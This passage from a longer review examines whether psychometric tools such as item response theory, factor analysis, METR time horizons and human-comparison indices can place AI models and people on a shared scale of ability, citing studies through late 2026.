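Some studies find much closer agreement. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, gave college algebra questions to six models. Item parameters estimated from GPT-3.5's answers correlated above 0.8 with those estimated from students' answers. But each model's proficiency varied too little to resemble that of a class of students, and only a mixture of models came close to the students' variation.

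Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, review this work and report a rank correlation of 0.87 for GPT-3.5, with a typical error of 1.90 in the difficulties themselves. The items' difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. If they were evenly spread, guessing 0 for every item would give a typical error of about 1.2, so GPT-3.5 put the questions in nearly the right order but estimated their difficulty less accurately than a constant guess would. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to models answering too accurately and giving answers that are too much alike. In another study they review, ten models made a Brazilian achievement test of 1,031 items look easier than it is.

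One experiment used 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school pupils had answered. The pupils produced 267 different patterns of right and wrong answers. When asked to answer as a typical pupil, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced five different answer sheets in 536 attempts, and 64% of the attempts were perfect. Across eight model configurations, the rank correlation between the problems' difficulty for the model and for the pupils ranged from 0.00 to 0.66. The researchers then told the model which of five skills each imaginary pupil had mastered, for instance that the pupil could subtract simple fractions but not borrow from a whole number. The correlation for Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode rose from 0.24 to 0.86.

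This is useful to exam boards, but it is weak evidence that models and people find the same things hard. The prompt specifies which skills the model should get wrong, and therefore supplies much of the human order of difficulty. Vaguer instructions have little effect. When Li and colleagues told models to answer as weak students, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

Models also don't reliably predict how hard people will find a question. When Li and colleagues tested this, GPT-5's predictions had an average correlation of 0.34 with the difficulty measured in field tests, lower than the 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of reading and writing questions.

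### Questions that shift between groups

Psychometricians test for differential item functioning by comparing how two groups of equal ability perform on each question. This identifies the questions that are harder for one group than for the other, which a correlation across a whole exam doesn't do.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this kind between people and language models. It would need people and models of similar ability, as well as each person's answers, and public datasets often give only the share of people who were right. The closest is a second analysis by Säuberli and colleagues. They used item parameters that an American testing programme had estimated from schoolchildren to calculate an average pupil's chance of answering each item correctly, then compared it with the models' probabilities. The children's actual pass rates correlated almost perfectly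 with these predictions, as expected. The models' correlations were low, and most were not statistically significant.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, show that translating a question can substantially change how hard it is for AI models. They gave translated versions of two benchmarks to about 100 models. To put each language on the same scale as English, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages, then tested whether the difficulty of the remaining items differed from English. On school mathematics, 48.3% of the tested items were significantly easier or harder than in English, after allowing for the language being harder overall. On general knowledge, the figure was 31.8% overall and 69% in Swahili. Among the items that shifted, the average shift was large enough to change a model's chance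 of answering correctly by about 38 percentage points, starting from 50%.

Yet the rankings of whole models stayed fairly similar. Dhar and colleagues picked half of the items using their difficulties in one language, then ranked other models on those items in another language. The rankings correlated with those from the full benchmark at 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for general knowledge. Shifts in difficulty in opposite directions partly cancel in a total score, but not when someone uses that score to predict a particular answer, as extrapolation requires. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The study included no people, so its percentages can't be applied to comparisons between people and models.

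### Time as a measure of difficulty

The best case for measuring AI on a human scale comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR pays people with relevant expertise to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful ones take. It then has models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of this form:

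P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time people take to do the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of t as the difficulty and the logarithm of h as the ability, but METR bases the difficulty on how long people take instead of estimating it from the models' answers.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, calculate that since GPT-4 the tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time have taken people about a fifth as long as those the models complete half the time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had a horizon of 16 hours, meaning it was expected to complete half the tasks that take people that long. The curve relating success rate to human time then gives it a success rate of about 88% on tasks of an hour and a half and about 12% on tasks of 160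 hours. These rates would be the same if human time had no bearing on success, so human time clearly helps predict whether a model will complete a task, though the result remains uncertain over a wide range of task lengths.

The time a task takes people probably predicts AI performance better than exam difficulty does, for two reasons. First, METR's tasks range from very short ones to many hours of work, while questions on one exam take people roughly similar times, and any measure predicts better over a wide range. Second, long tasks have more steps at which something can go wrong, so the number of steps can predict failure even if people and models fail at different ones.

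Errors in the human times make the measurement less exact than it looks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In March, METR estimated that correcting such errors might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The errors make the fitted curve too flat, so for a model that passes most of the tasks, the curve crosses 50% at too long a task length.

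Leaving out people's failed attempts lowers METR's time horizons, because the time for a task that defeated several people comes only from those who completed it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could also change the trend.

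In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Extending the scale takes a lot of skilled work, since having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours.

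Money won't solve the problem with tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's report *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour time horizon on software tasks doesn't predict either result, however long these two judgement tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs and that models do worse on messier ones.

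The online essay *The "Length" of "Horizons"* questions whether time can serve as a common unit of difficulty. Factoring an enormous number and persuading Vladimir Putin to end a war are both hard, but it makes little sense to ask which takes more hours. This means that METR's time horizon applies only to the kind of task METR measured and that another kind needs its own curve, but it doesn't undermine METR's results on software.

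### ARC-AGI-3 and gaps that close

Some tests are designed to find what people can do and machines cannot. ARC-AGI-3 puts the test-taker in small game-like environments without instructions, so part of the task is to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. A difference like this would make extrapolation from human exams unreliable, since models that did very well on difficult mathematics failed at games people could pick up.

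By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted. It scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Scores also rose on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

The order of difficulty for models can change within months, so a comparison with people soon goes out of date, and no particular gap should be taken as a permanent limit of AI. But the 30-point difference between the two setups shows that the result still depends on how the tester connects the model to the game. Developers have also been able to work towards ARC-AGI-3 since the day it was released. A high score now is therefore good evidence about games of that kind, but weaker evidence that developers have closed similar gaps that no benchmark measures.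 When ARC-AGI-3 came out, it still contained tasks that were easy for people and nearly impossible for the best models, even after years of progress on the earlier ARC-AGI tests.

### Cognitive dark matter

Mineault and colleagues propose that such gaps exist because models learn mostly from what people have written and recorded, which contains the results of thinking but little of the thinking itself. For example, people rarely write down how they noticed that a plan was failing or why they dropped it. The researchers use the term "cognitive dark matter" for the missing brain functions, which shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. These include metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning and common sense. Models would then perform unevenly on tasks that look similar to people, a pattern called jaggedness, because the training data contains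 some abilities and not others.

The main example is a web app for practising chess endgames with a checkmate in one move. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could not reliably build one from a single prompt. They wrote hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with draggable pieces, but the puzzles often had impossible positions. A novice programmer might fail at the draggable pieces but would check that the puzzles worked. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had imported a chess library that could have checked the positions, but didn't use it for that.

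Mineault and colleagues also point to METR's data. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, the tasks it completes 50% of the time would be about three times as long as those it completes 80% of the time. The measured ratio is about five for models since GPT-4 and about 25 for people. Mineault and colleagues attribute the difference to people's ability to notice and repair their mistakes. The human ratio may have other causes, however. Pooling people of different skill makes success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer, and so does anything besides length that makes a task hard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another online essay, notes that METR itself plays down its data on human success rates because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

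The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores once the test existed fits Mineault and colleagues' argument that progress is fastest where developers have good data and a clear measure of success. It fits less well with their argument that closing such gaps calls for new kinds of data, such as eye-tracking, recordings of people thinking aloud, and brain activity measured during complex tasks. OpenAI went from under 1% to 70% in eight months, probably without such data. If so, at least some of the dark matter is within reach of ordinary training. Researchers have improved audio and video models in small studies by training them on brain recordings, but the large datasets that the proposal needs do not exist yet.

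## Do AI abilities rise and fall together as human abilities do?

People with good verbal skills tend to have better memories and spatial skills too. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this kind of pattern in 1904, and it lets psychologists roughly predict how someone will do on one mental test from their score on another. If AI abilities are correlated in the same way, a tester could run a few benchmarks on a new model and estimate its results on many more.

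### The pattern in people

People's scores on two different mental tests correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). Factor analysis of such scores yields a general factor, a single dimension on which every test loads positively. This factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores. Beneath it are narrower group factors, such as visual processing, short-term memory and quantitative knowledge. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the dominant theory of human intelligence, has about 16 of them. A person's vocabulary is therefore some evidence about her ability to rotate shapes in her head, and better evidence about her reading.

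The human general factor depends little on the choice of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which independently built sets of tests gave general factors that correlated above 0.95. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the general factor. Spearman thought of it as a mental energy that every task draws on. Thomson argued in 1916 that the same correlations between tests would arise if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities. According to a third theory, mutualism, abilities begin separately and help one another grow. So a general factor doesn't by itself establish that one ability lies behind all the tests.

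Many studies of models use principal component analysis instead of factor analysis. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between test-takers as one number can. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, its share of the variation is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If every pair of tests correlates at r = 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance across five tests and 52.5% across twenty. Even with five unrelated tests, it would explain 20%. A study with few benchmarks therefore reports a larger share from the same correlations. Factor analysis excludes the variation specific to each test, so it gives a share closer to r. Average correlations are safer to compare across studies than shares of variance.

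### The first studies of models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, a little above the human figure, but three factors fit the scores better than one. Burnell and colleagues interpreted the factors as comprehension (33% of the variation), reasoning (17%) and language modelling (31%), which here means predicting the next word of ordinary text. The factors were correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, were better at reasoning and worse at language modelling.

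Burnell and colleagues warn that their sample of 29 models was small and that the fit was poor. The three-factor solution scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it. The next model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 scored below zero. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, found much the same factors, but it used the same models.

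Ilić and Gignac used a far larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and removed apparent near-copies, partly by comparing names, which left 591. Scores on all 12 tests correlated positively with one another, at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation.

The group factors matched the human ones less well. Ilić and Gignac expected four from the theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. That structure produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they replaced it with a general factor and one other factor combining knowledge with reading. They point out that knowledge and reading are hard to separate in people too.

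The general factor is stronger in models than in people, but much of the difference may come from the tests. Models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, and longer tests are more reliable, which raises the correlations between them. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Their tests were also all verbal or mathematical, with nothing on spatial ability, memory span or speed. The verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard set of intelligence tests for people, correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. The models' 0.63 is only slightly higher, though the comparison is rough because the six short tests cover only mathematics and history.

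### Larger samples and newer models

Later studies mostly agree that one factor dominates AI models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. It found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, used a more varied set of benchmarks and found that the first principal component accounts for a smaller share of the variation, about half. All the main benchmarks have positive weights on it. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise. It is high for models that do well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but badly at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component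 were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Many models had never taken many of the benchmarks, so the analysis filled the gaps with estimates based on similar cases, and a component this weak may partly reflect those estimates.

Epoch AI has also published correlations between pairs of benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark does. Some of the correlations were calculated from as few as five models with scores on both benchmarks.

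In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test of competing structures. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well structures specified in advance reproduce the data, on the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks. They compared six structures, including one ability for everything, a separate and unrelated ability for each benchmark, and a hierarchy like the one psychologists use for people. They preferred one in which each answer depends on both a general factor and a factor specific to the benchmark.

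The human-style hierarchy predicted held-back answers almost as well as the preferred structure, scoring 0.94 against 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The structure with six unrelated abilities also scored 0.95, though it reproduced the correlations between questions less well. The evidence for a general factor is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular arrangement of abilities beneath it. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions across benchmarks, the more flexible structures still fitted well, so a benchmark's label, such as "reasoning", is a poor guide to which questions go together.

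Krakauer asks whether the general factor is changing. He collected scores for 39 models, but only 19 had results on all five of his core benchmarks. Among those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. When he split the models by release date, it accounted for 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer suggests that developers had all been taking the same approach, using larger models and more data, and then began to specialise.

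Each of those two groups contained seven models. A correlation of 0.90 measured on seven cases has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.99, so the fall may be due to chance. Krakauer had only four models for the period after September 2024, and he says he cannot confirm a second factor. The later models also scored higher on average, and when most models approach the top of a test, their scores have less room to differ, which tends to lower correlations.

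He also reports that after he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of trade-offs, for instance between knowledge and coding, but the arithmetic would produce nearly the same figure without any. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so they can't all rise together. If five scores sum to zero and vary equally, their correlations average −0.25. Some of the detail may still be real, such as the remaining link between competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, but it rests on only 19 models.

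### Newer and larger models are better at everything

Suppose two models come out in one year and two in the next, and all four take the same two tests:

| Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| First year, model 1 | 20 | 30 |
| First year, model 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Second year, model 3 | 70 | 80 |
| Second year, model 4 | 80 | 70 |

Within each year, the model that is better at A is worse at B, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, the correlation is about +0.92, and the first component accounts for 96% of the variation. Someone choosing between the two newest models would be wrong to infer from the pooled correlation that the one that is better at A is also better at B.

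Psychologists would get a similar result if they tested six-year-olds and adults together, because the adults would do better on nearly everything. They avoid this by comparing people of about the same age. Studies of models often can't, because too few models are released around the same time. METR's time horizon scores, for example, cover models from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Epoch AI notes that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

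Krakauer tried to correct for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below it. All ten correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The exact figures are unreliable with only 19 models, but time evidently doesn't account for the whole pattern.

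Release dates can't explain much of the correlation among Ilić and Gignac's models, because the middle half reached the leaderboard within about 100 days of one another. Size is the other obvious explanation, since the models ranged from about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to tens of billions and more. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the score that each model's size would predict. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was mostly a proxy for model size.

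His correction may not go far enough, because a model's parameter count doesn't reflect how much data and computing power went into training it. But a general factor that comes from size is just as useful for some purposes. If larger networks are better at everything, size is a common cause of their abilities, and a tester who knows that a model is large and good at law can reasonably expect it to be good at history.

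The inference is weaker when a developer improves a model without making it larger. In Hardy and colleagues' data, instruction tuning was associated with a large gain on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark, but a loss on the factor specific to MuSR, a benchmark of puzzles set in long stories. The estimate of the loss was much less stable than that of the gain. Correlations across models of many sizes would not have predicted the loss, because they mostly reflect the effects of scaling everything up at once.

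The general factor is also more useful for sorting models roughly than for identifying the best ones. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard by the general factor, correcting for things like who had submitted each model. About 90% of the models in the original top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one stayed in the top 1%.

Krakauer lists other ways models differ from a human population. Developers design each model to beat its predecessors, train models on overlapping internet text, and know which benchmarks their customers will look at. Any of these could make scores rise together. Schools also prepare pupils for exams, but developers redesign the models themselves using earlier results.

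### Abilities that leave no trace

Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between test-takers. The ADeLe Team, researchers who have built their own method of rating what a task demands, point out that it therefore finds no factor for an ability that nearly all the models of a generation have, or that nearly all of them lack. For example, an analysis of healthy adults would not reveal an ability to walk across a room, however much everything else depended on it.

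When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models all scored so close to zero that there was almost no variation for a factor analysis to use. Half a year later, leading models scored high enough for their results to differ, so the benchmark could have contributed to a factor.

According to the ADeLe Team, this is one reason why studies disagree about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three, Ilić found one, and Epoch AI's analysis suggested two, but each used a different generation of models and a limited set of tests. Researchers can compare human results from different decades because the human population changes slowly. AI models change faster, so a factor found among the models of 2023 may not exist among those of 2026, even if every calculation was correct.

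The ADeLe Team goes further and says that it is inconsistent to credit models with only one to three underlying capabilities while also calling their abilities jagged. That doesn't follow, as another invented example shows:

| | Law exam | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 5 |
| Model B | 80 | 10 |
| Model C | 90 | 15 |
| Average person | 50 | 95 |

Among the three models, the correlation is +1 and a single factor accounts for all the variation. Yet every model is far better than people at law and far worse at the puzzles. This unevenness doesn't affect the correlation because the calculation removes each test's average, and here the unevenness is entirely in the averages. A strong general factor rules out each model having its own peculiar strengths, but all the models could still share strengths and weaknesses that differ from people's.

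Haznitrama and colleagues report a similar result alongside their 75% factor. They gave ten models a test of spatial working memory, in which the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people working from memory scored 0.88 out of 1 on the hard picture version. Several models scored close to zero, although their prompts included every earlier move. GPT-5's score on a picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description, so its difficulty was largely with the picture. Across all the tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse on the versions that people found harder. For the other eight models, the agreement with people was near zero or negative.

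### Human categories applied to models

A general factor could also hide differences between people and AI systems in which abilities rise and fall together. In *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted 37 benchmarks into categories of human ability, such as understanding, analysis, summarising and commonsense reasoning. They then regrouped the benchmarks, putting together those that ranked 52 models similarly. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, to reduce the effect of size.

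Some of the human categories matched the results. Exam-style benchmarks formed one group, and two mathematics benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.86. But understanding and analysis fell into separate groups, and the three summarising benchmarks were each in a different group. Zan and colleagues contrast this with people, who can usually analyse and summarise a text if they understand it well. Commonsense reasoning also split, with a benchmark about social situations correlating at only 0.20 with one about what happens next in a scene, and at 0.06 with one about everyday physical tasks.

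The study includes no people, so the human half of the comparison is an assumption. That assumption may well be sound for understanding and summarising, but nobody tested it by giving a group of readers these 37 benchmarks. Summarising scores are also a crude measure, because researchers often calculate them from the similarity between a model's summary and one a person wrote. Two such benchmarks could disagree because their reference summaries differ in style. The near-zero correlations in commonsense reasoning are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that a good score on one "common sense" benchmark does not predict a good score on another. The groups also changed when Zan and colleagues looked at models with 10 to 20 billion parameters, which again shows how much the structure depends on the models in the sample.

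### One ability, or many that developers improve together

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis of principal components, offers two explanations for the general factor in models, both of which would produce similar benchmark scores. In the explanation he calls "deep", a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does not improve the others, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

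Abilities have risen together in some AI systems but not in others. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict words in largely unfiltered web text, and they overtook specialised systems at many language tasks without being trained for each one.

Burnham regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would not need such data if the deep explanation were entirely right. But the benefits of that data might still spread to other tasks.

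To tell the deep world from the contingent one, Burnham suggests checking whether a benchmark that measures something unusual, and that has not leaked into training data, correlates with general capability. It should in the deep world, but not in the contingent world, because no developer has worked on what it measures. It is hard to know what counts as unusual for a model when its training data are secret. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the top models do badly on them, which would make the well-known ones an unfair sample.

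A training experiment would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could take copies of one model, train each on a different skill, and measure whether the untrained skills improve. The copies would all have the same size and age, so differences in size or age could not explain the result. Kordi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with difficulty levels instead of skills, and found that the gains shrank as the test questions moved further from the difficulty level used in training. That result is closer to the contingent picture, but their models were small and their training was brief by developers' standards.

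The picture version of Raven's matrices is close to the unusual benchmark Burnham has in mind. Each item is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker has to work out the rule. In people, such reasoning tests are among the strongest indicators of the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues found that their three tests combined correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but the Raven pictures alone correlated at only 0.09.

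If that result held up, it would be one of the clearest differences between the human and AI patterns. But only ten models were tested, and the 95% interval, about −0.57 to 0.68, includes ordinary human values. The models also sometimes described shapes that weren't in the picture, so a low score may reflect poor vision more than poor reasoning. Running the same test on a hundred models, in pictures and in text, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

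The two explanations predict different results on tasks that nobody has tested yet. If the deep explanation is right, a model's general score should predict how well it will do on an unfamiliar task, much as it would for a person. If the contingent one is right, the general score could keep rising every year and still be a poor guide to any task that developers have not worked on.

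## Can people and AI systems be placed on one scale of ability?

Anyone who claims that AI has reached "human level" assumes a scale that includes people. Chess has such a scale, the Elo rating, because people and programs can play each other and gain points by winning. A human beginner has about 800 points, and the highest human rating on record is 2882. General ability has no such scale. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which helps to rank models against each other but doesn't show where a person would rank among them.

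### How wide is the human range?

An older debate was over how much of the scale people would occupy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that they occupy a narrow band, with the village idiot and Einstein close together. One reason is that human brains are nearly identical compared with other possible brains. If the band is narrow, AI could go from poor human ability to genius very quickly. *The range of human intelligence*, an essay from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that the band is wide. It cites a 1957 study in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, and a Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

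The group also looked at how long machines took to go from beginner level to the level of the best people. Chess took about 49 years (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). The video game StarCraft took about 21 years, but only to reach the level of strong professionals (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). Go took more than 30 years, ending in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). The start date for Go is a rough guess, because early programs seldom entered tournaments and so had no ratings.

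AI systems took only three years, from 2012 to 2015, to cross the human range in sorting photographs into categories, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). But the human range is much less certain here. The bottom is the median error rate of five people, 19%. The top is the 5.1% error rate of a single annotator who had practised on a few hundred images. Go champions train for years, but hardly anyone trains to classify photographs, so the best possible human result could be a good deal better.

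A crossing time depends on both how far researchers had to go and how fast they were making progress, so the figures of three and 30 years don't mean that the human range in Go is ten times as wide. Much of the gap between a Go beginner and a champion also comes from practice, whereas Yudkowsky's argument was about brains. A fairer test of his argument would compare people who had trained equally.

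The histories are still decent evidence that "human level" can cover a long stretch of a scale. They are weaker evidence about general models, because each of these programs did one thing, and nobody can average the times for chess and photographs into a time for general ability. A general model reaches human level in different years on different tasks, and some recent gaps, such as the one on ARC-AGI-3, closed within months. AI Impacts is cautious about what human variation implies for AI, because harmful mutations keep arising and would make people differ in intelligence however hard intelligence is to build. Similarly, breaking a random part can make a machine much worse even if the machine was hard to design.

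Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that a single scale of general intelligence makes sense. To place a person and an AI system on one scale, someone has to list the tasks that count and decide how much each one matters. Another list with other weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different result. People do badly on many possible lists, since they can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

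This objection applies more strongly to comparing people with AI than to comparing people with each other. When abilities rise and fall together, the weights hardly affect the ranking. In the invented example of the law exam and the picture puzzles, Model C beats Models A and B whatever the weights are. But Model C scored 90 on the law exam and 15 on the puzzles, while the average person scored 50 and 95. With equal weights, the person wins by 72.5 to 52.5. If law counts for 80% of the total, the model wins by 75 to 59.

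### Adding people to an index of models

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a form of item response theory to combine each model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to this scale by treating each group of people as another model, using the groups' scores from published studies.

On the lab's scale, average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with the experts, and GPT-5 was slightly above them at 2.81. The lab got this sensible order only by leaving out eight of its 38 benchmarks, all of them easy for people. When it included them, average people scored above the experts.

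This happened because the index rates a benchmark as difficult if models do badly on it. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests that models used to fail, so their good scores gave them a very high estimated ability. The experts had mostly taken hard science tests. Leaving out the eight benchmarks corrects the order of the human groups, but it also removes the tasks on which people were furthest ahead of models. The lab therefore concludes only that models passed domain experts on technical and scientific questions in 2025.

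There are also few human scores, only two to four for most groups. The 40% score for skilled generalists on a set of competition mathematics problems came from a single computer science student. The 90% score for top performers on the same problems came from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

More data would not have made a single scale fit both people and AI systems. In a statistical model with one ability, a person or AI system with more of it should score higher on every benchmark. Most people score nearly perfectly on certain visual puzzles but close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, and differences in a single ability cannot explain both.

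### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026 the lab published a version with four abilities per test-taker. The test-takers are AI models and nine groups of people. The groups range from average people to committees of experts and include two groups of high-school students.

Each benchmark has a difficulty, a weight for each of the four abilities, and a minimum score that a test-taker would get by guessing. The calculation multiplies each ability by its weight, adds the results and subtracts the difficulty. An S-shaped curve then converts this into an expected score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a four-option test has a difficulty of 4, a weight of 1 for both science and puzzles, and a weight of 0 for the other two abilities. A test-taker with an ability of 2 in both science and puzzles has a weighted total of 4, equal to the difficulty, and so does one with 4 in science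 and 0 in puzzles. Both have an expected score of 62.5%, halfway between the 25% they would get by guessing and 100%.

Psychometricians call such a model compensatory, because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. It poorly describes a task that needs both. The lab tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge on an answer. Its choice of a compensatory model therefore reflects the available data more than how the tasks work.

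The lab named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

| Axis | Typical tests | Leading models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Graduate science, research mathematics | Above all nine human groups |
| Agentic Capabilities | Long tasks, such as fixing software | About level with skilled generalists |
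| Legacy QA | Older question sets | Below people, but the newest models haven't taken them |

The lab says that the science axis measures breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, the best model scored 81% and the human experts 43%, but an expert has usually studied one area of chemistry and the test covers much more than that. The puzzle result may be out of date, since GPT-6.2 Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-2 came later.

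Four axes predicted held-back scores much better than one, which is good evidence that a single number loses important information. The positions of the human groups are much less certain. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes.

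The lab added two assumptions to make the runs agree on the axes. The first is that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. The second is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on all four abilities, and committees are at least as good as their members. The second assumption is plausible, but it means that part of the human ranking is assumed rather than found. Experts have rarely taken the easy puzzle tests, so their lead over models in Fluid Intelligence is probably due in part to this assumption.

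Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. The leading models had probably overtaken average people on Fluid Intelligence in the six runs, but hadn't in the four. The four also placed people so much lower on Agentic Capabilities that models would soon pass every human group. The lab uses the six runs to forecast that models will reach expert level on Fluid Intelligence by spring 2027, but the other four explain the scores equally well.

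### Rating the questions

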